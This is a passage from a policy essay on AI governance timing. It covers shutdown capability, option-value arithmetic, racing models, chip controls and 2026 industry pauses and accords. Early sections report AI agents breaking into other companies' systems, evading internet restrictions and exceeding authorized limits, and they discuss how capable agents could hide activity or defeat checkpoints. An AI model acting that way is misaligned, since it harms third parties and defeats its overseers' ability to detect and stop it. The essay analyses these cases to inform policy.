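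It is also some evidence against his optimism about moral understanding. These agents were far more capable than GPT-4o and could presumably have explained why breaking into another company's computers is wrong.

### Could operators still pull the plug?

In all of these cases, people could still stop the systems. A sceptic can fairly say that no AI system has yet escaped human control for good, and that the incidents, like the false alarms at NORAD, were failures of particular safeguards that other safeguards made up for. The evidence from 2026 suggests that people are able to control today's AI systems, though they sometimes fail to do so.

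A working off switch still isn't enough. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, work out which systems are responsible, and stop them before they do damage. Switching off an agent doesn't recover data it has stolen or remove software it has left on other people's computers. It also doesn't stop copies on other people's machines, and anyone can already download some capable models, including Qwen.

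Stopping a system can also be disruptive. OpenAI could halt a training run with a loss of time and money. A hospital that depended on agents might hesitate to switch them off on suspicion alone, particularly if earlier suspicions had been wrong. Making a system easy to stop also makes it easier for someone to misuse the switch, as the planted requests showed. If a forged message could stop a hospital's agents, an attacker could disrupt the hospital without breaking into anything else.

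A more capable agent could make each of these problems worse by hiding its activity better, doing damage faster, and being so useful that people are reluctant to interrupt it. The incidents don't show that this will happen, because no agent in them had to defeat a determined attempt to switch it off. The successful shutdowns also don't show that a much more capable system would be as easy to stop. The record is biased too, because companies can report only the incidents they have discovered.

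Monitoring may improve as well, and developers can use AI systems to watch other AI systems. One way to tell which side is gaining is to measure how long operators take to find out after an agent first goes outside its limits. In the attack on Hugging Face, they took about nine days.

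## What the distinction implies for the urgency of AI governance

The difference between an uncontrolled danger and an uncontrollable one affects when a government should act, but not the expected-harm claim. A government can wait for better evidence if it could still stop the danger later, but if it probably couldn't, waiting may do more harm than acting too soon.

### The price of waiting

Suppose that a danger has a 5% chance of being real and would then do 100 units of damage. A government can prevent it for certain by spending 2 units now. Or it can wait until it learns whether the danger is real. If it isn't, the government has spent nothing. If it is, the government can spend 10 units on trying to control it, and the attempt works with probability *q*. The expected cost of waiting is

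0.05 × (10 + 100(1 − *q*)).

Waiting leads to a loss of 1 if *q* is 0.9 and 5 if *q* is 0.1, while acting now leads to a loss of 2 in either case. The two losses are equal when *q* is 0.7. The chance that the danger is real and the damage it would do are the same throughout, so the loss from waiting changes only because of how controllable the danger would be later.

The numbers are made up, and changing them moves the break-even point.

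| Assumptions | Acting now is cheaper if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.7 |
| The danger has a 10% chance of being real | 0.9 |
| The danger has a 3% chance of being real | 0.43 |
| Acting now costs 3 | 0.5 |
| Acting now removes only half of the danger | 0.3 |

If the chance is under 2%, acting now costs more than the total expected damage, so it isn't worthwhile even if control would be impossible later. Someone who thinks, as Newport does, that superintelligence is a fairy tale can therefore accept everything Hinton says about control and still see no urgency.

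Later control also depends on noticing the danger in time, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Suppose people notice it in 70% of cases and control works in 90% of those. The expected loss from waiting is then 2.2, slightly more than from acting now, even though control rarely fails once people try it.

This way of thinking comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A company that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but once the valley is flooded, nobody can restore it, even if people later discover how much they valued it. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

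Advice to wait for more information can be misleading when the decision is whether to regulate AI. Arrow and Fisher's cautious landowner delays developing the valley, but a government that delays regulating AI lets development go ahead. That is closer to flooding the valley while experts are still studying it.

### Rules can be hard to undo too

Opponents of early regulation can use the same economics. Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) describes two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution may do lasting damage, which is a reason to act early. But a power company that installs an expensive filter can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait.

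In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant that decays by 2% a year. Each ton now does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that will become either $10 or $30, with equal probability. By an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy's benefits are $2.5 billion, so the government should adopt it at once. But a government that waited ten years, and then acted only if the damage was $30, would do $87 million better, because there is a 50% chance that it would never have to spend the $2 billion. If the pollutant decays by only 1% a year, acting at once is better by $162 million. Slower decay also raises the total damage, so unlike the simpler example above, this one doesn't separate the effect of persistence from the effect of size.

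Pindyck then increases the uncertainty without changing the average, so that the damage is either nothing or $40 a ton. The advantage of waiting grows to $506 million, because the government would lose more by paying for a policy that turns out to be useless, and if the news is bad, it can still adopt the policy and end all further emissions. People who fear an uncontrollable AI reject that last assumption. Whether knowing so little about AI is a reason to wait or to act early therefore depends on whether later rules would still work.

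AI rules can also become hard to undo. A licensing law creates an agency, a compliance consulting industry, and a few licensed companies that don't want new competitors, all of which would resist repeal. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by writing rules that expire unless renewed.

Delay also forgoes benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and would have about 1,400 if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching a superintelligence that would kill everyone with probability *x*, and otherwise achieve that death rate, then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more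 than 40, or *x* is below about 97%. He also finds that the best delay for safety research to lower the risk is usually under ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

The acceptable risk depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to a third. Bostrom also counts only people alive now and leaves later generations for another paper. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

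The two positions may be closer on governance than they seem. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A short pause at the right moment requires someone who can impose it on every leading developer at short notice, and nobody can do that today. So even someone who accepts his argument for speed has reason to start building that ability now.

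### The same reasoning applied to the climate

An early start can be more valuable for climate change too. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best policy when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is more valuable when learning is slow and tipping points are close. If fossil emissions continue at the present rate for ten more years, they will add roughly 0.17°C of warming, and an ice sheet may not recover from that.

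There is also less left to learn about the older dangers. We already know that dirty air kills people. In the example above, a danger that is certainly real costs at least 10 to deal with later and 2 to deal with now, so waiting is a mistake whatever *q* is. The timing argument therefore counts against putting off pollution and climate change until AI has been dealt with. It counts equally against dealing with the present dangers first and leaving AI until afterwards, which is roughly what the Brookings commentary recommended.

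People learn about a technology partly by developing it, so stopping development entirely would also stop some of the learning. OpenAI's engineers learned how their agents behave in groups by running 1,200 of them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a developer who learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. Scaling up is dangerous because nobody can reverse it, while waiting postpones the benefits. The developer cares less about the harm than society does, or stands to gain more from success, so it tends to scale up too fast.

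They propose an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the developer may advance in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that no other policy in their model gives society a better worst-case outcome across everything the developer might privately learn. Other policies may do as well, but this is the only one of them that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The reason for going slowly, which comes from Arrow and Fisher, is that if bad news arrives next year, people will be glad that development has not gone further.

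Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also find that gradual adoption is best when society is still learning about the risks. Less obviously, they find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, people should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, which is almost the opposite of what a company in a race would do.

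But Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator deals with one developer, can measure how advanced its technology is, and can enforce the cap. A real regulator would find each of these difficult.

### How many chances will people get?

If people will have several more chances to intervene, *q* is high and waiting is reasonable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs this line of thought as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

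1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints people decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to let it have weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
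4. So people can prevent the danger by making the right decisions at these checkpoints.

Pinker's advice not to build a malevolent computer addresses only the decision to build. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in their *Noema* essay, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, that before an AI could do without people, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, chip manufacture, and the building of power plants and data centres. They expect this to take a long time, because robots, unlike software, can't be copied in an instant. Each step towards such an economy would be a warning that a hypothetical danger was becoming a pressing one. They think that until then the danger merits some research but shouldn't be a global priority.

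They also compare the case for urgency to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of infinite punishment outweighs any doubt about whether hell exists. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but it doesn't apply to the calculations above, where the damage is finite and waiting is the better choice if the probability is low enough.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints by hacking, trading or persuading people. Richards and colleagues anticipate part of this. They recommend training people to resist manipulation by AI and developing software to detect it, much as companies already do against fraudulent emails. Such training should help against ordinary scams and moderately capable systems, but it seems very unlikely to be enough against something far more persuasive than any human.

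Having several checkpoints is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of five checkpoints has an 80% chance of stopping the danger. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But if a single cause, such as commercial pressure or one very capable system, would defeat all of them together, the chance is one in five. Swoboda and colleagues in effect reply that the later checkpoints share a cause of failure, because the system that people are trying to stop is working against every one of them.

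The argument also moves from having an opportunity in step 3 to being able to prevent the danger in step 4. The man with the dripping tap has an opportunity every day to fix it. Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision whether to build superintelligence the most promising checkpoint, but even there they expect companies to become less willing to hold back as more money is at stake.

### Is AI just another failure of will?

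If the best time to act is before anyone builds a superintelligence, sceptics can point to a gap in Hinton's contrast, because AI development is uncontrolled in the same way as the burning of carbon. Companies train larger models because they expect to make money, and governments allow it because they want growth and fear falling behind. Oil companies and oil-producing states have very similar reasons for producing oil.

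Sceptics can also argue that any rule about AI would depend on the same parliaments, courts and treaties that have handled carbon so badly. If these institutions don't work, a new AI law will fail too, so it makes sense to repair them first. Better institutions would help with every danger, including those killing people now. On this view, Lunenfeld and Chiang are right to look at who holds power before looking at machines.

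Much of this is correct, and it weakens the contrast between AI and the other dangers. It doesn't make AI less urgent, though, because if we wait to control AI's development, it may produce systems we are unable to control, as happened with the rabbits after Austin released them.

It also doesn't follow that general repairs have to come first. Rebuilding courts and public trust takes many years, and governments with serious failings helped to cut missile numbers and protect the ozone layer without fixing everything else first. Sceptics have a stronger case when they say that AI rules need competent regulators and independent courts, so some of the money for AI safety should go to those institutions. As the table above shows, an early measure that removes only half of the danger is worth taking in fewer cases.

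### Rivals who would both rather stop

Some AI executives say they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement."

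Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask what makes agreement hard. In their model, each of two firms develops a technology until it decides to stop, after which it can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. Early on, when the risk is low, each firm keeps going regardless of what the other does. Later, when the risk is high enough, each would rather stop if the other stops too.

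If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, they both stop by a definite point, roughly when another month of development would raise a firm's profits by, say, 2% but carry a 2% chance of disaster. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue. If the news takes too long to arrive, the firm that stops loses ground while its rival continues. Racing until disaster strikes then becomes a stable outcome, although both firms would prefer to avoid it.

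The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, the race always ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection usually helps, but it can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

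As in the noisy restaurant, where guests can't tell whether anyone else has lowered their voice, this suggests that better ways of checking on rivals could do more than appeals to conscience. But even the good outcome may be bad for everyone else, because the firms weigh the risk of disaster against their own profits, and a disaster would also kill people who own no shares in either firm. The firms would therefore accept more risk than society should want. The model also has only two firms, while a real agreement would have to cover more companies, in countries that distrust one another.

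### Uranium and chips

To check that a rival has stopped, inspectors need something to measure. With nuclear weapons, they look for uranium and plutonium, because nobody can make a weapon without such material. Afina and Lewis (2023) explain in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that these materials have distinctive signatures, so routine inspections can reveal secret work from the tiniest traces. AI is essentially software, which they consider difficult or impossible to contain, particularly once developers release it openly.

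However, training the most capable models does require physical equipment, including large numbers of specialized chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count this as a real similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. The United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power when the paper was written.

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
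| Who can produce them | Few states can enrich uranium or extract plutonium on an industrial scale | Very few factories can make the most advanced chips |
| What inspectors can detect | Tiny radioactive traces | No comparable trace, but large data centres need conspicuous amounts of electricity |
| Peaceful and dangerous uses | Most power reactors run on uranium far below weapons grade | The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one |
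| Copying the finished product | Every new bomb needs more material | Anyone with the files can copy a trained model |

The most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI models can be copied. A developer that has trained one model can make a thousand copies without training it again, while a country has to find more uranium for each new bomb. If the developer publishes the model's files, nobody can get them back. Running the copies still takes chips, but far fewer than training did. Klyman and Piliero also note that companies made 51 notable models in 2023 and governments made two, so inspectors would have to deal mostly with private businesses. They cite Nvidia's repeated circumvention of American export controls as a sign of how strongly companies want to find loopholes.

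Governments could therefore use chips to limit the largest training runs, but not to control what people do with existing models. Even this may not last, because engineers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability as they find more efficient methods, and chips that weren't recorded when they left the factory are hard to find later. A government that wants to keep the option of tracking chips has a reason to start early, even if it hasn't decided whether to restrict anything.

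Afina and Lewis prefer something like the American drug regulator, with staged releases and independent audits, to nuclear inspections. Klyman and Piliero don't think inspections are the right model either, and suggest agreements about conduct, such as the one between the United States and the Soviet Union that required their navies to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Countries could similarly give notice before starting a large training run, which would provide some of the visibility that Fudenberg and Koh's good outcome depends on.

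### What companies and governments did in 2026

Whether anyone can control AI development depends partly on what people have already done. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry, as Prothom Alo reports. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave in much the same way when they can't count on their rivals to stop.

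In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, more than a thousand technology employees, including Amodei, asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, but it thinks they can delay it by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries.

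OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. In August OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an agent got around its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026).

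The companies took these pauses even though they cost money, so it is wrong to say that nobody can stop AI development even briefly. The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop for a few weeks. But each company acted after trouble with its own systems and set its own conditions for restarting, and its rivals had no duty to wait, so the pauses are weak evidence that the industry can stop for a year.

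In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a way to make restraint easier to verify. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, as ANI reported that month. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't tell either company what Meta is doing.

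On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on AI safety. The Associated Press called this an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. The government has some influence, since national security concerns had already delayed recent releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. But Trump has said he doesn't want restrictions that would make the United States "come in second to China."

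The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover models on the European market, so they give the Commission little say over a system that an American company trains and uses only in its own offices. A few days earlier, the Union had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit, until December 2027 or August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Those rules mostly address present harms, so the postponement delayed protection against them, but complaints about the burden on business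 explain the delay better than fear of superintelligence does.

Rivalry with China is the usual reason for not slowing down, so the talks between Washington and Beijing may matter more than anything else on this list. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds or allow either to inspect the other. The Soviet Union and the United States had a hotline for nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

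### Measures that help twice, and measures that compete

Some measures, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, reduce both present harm and future risk. Richards and colleagues also favour research on detecting manipulation by AI, which would protect people from scams today and might give warning of a more dangerous system later. If companies have to report incidents promptly, regulators will hear about fraud and privacy breaches as well as escaped agents. Stronger computer security keeps out human criminals and makes it harder for an AI agent to break into a hospital's or bank's systems.

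Other measures involve a real choice:

- **Open release.** Limits on publishing models make sense if the aim is to keep a dangerous system from spreading. Richards and colleagues object that they could also hamper efforts to make AI more transparent and to prevent monopolies, since outsiders can examine an open model and small companies can build on it.
- **Licences and caps on computing power.** These could slow the most dangerous work, but large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. They might increase the concentration of power that many critics consider the worst thing about AI today.
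- **Researchers' time.** If scientists have to answer questionnaires about extinction, they may spend less time checking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased.
- **Slower development.** A general slowdown would also delay whatever the same systems could do for medicine and clean energy.

The timing example shows why the two groups need different arguments. Suppose an early measure costs 2 but prevents 1.5 worth of fraud and other present harm, for a net cost of 0.5. Waiting also has an expected cost of 0.5, even if later control is certain to work, because there is a 5% chance that it will be needed and it would cost 10. If there is any doubt that later control will work, the measure is worth taking now. A sceptic who expects AI systems to stay controllable has little reason to oppose it.

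Worsening present harms adds to a measure's net harm. If that net harm rises from 2 to 3, the measure is worth taking only when later control has less than an even chance of working. People who want such measures therefore have to show that future systems would be hard to control, and the evidence for that is much less certain than the evidence for fraud.

People who argue for urgent AI governance can make a narrower argument in some cases, such as open release. A company can publish a private model later, but it can't take the model back after that. This is a good reason to delay releasing the few most capable models until people have tested them thoroughly. It is a poor reason to restrict the many smaller models that researchers and small companies already use, because a new rule wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.
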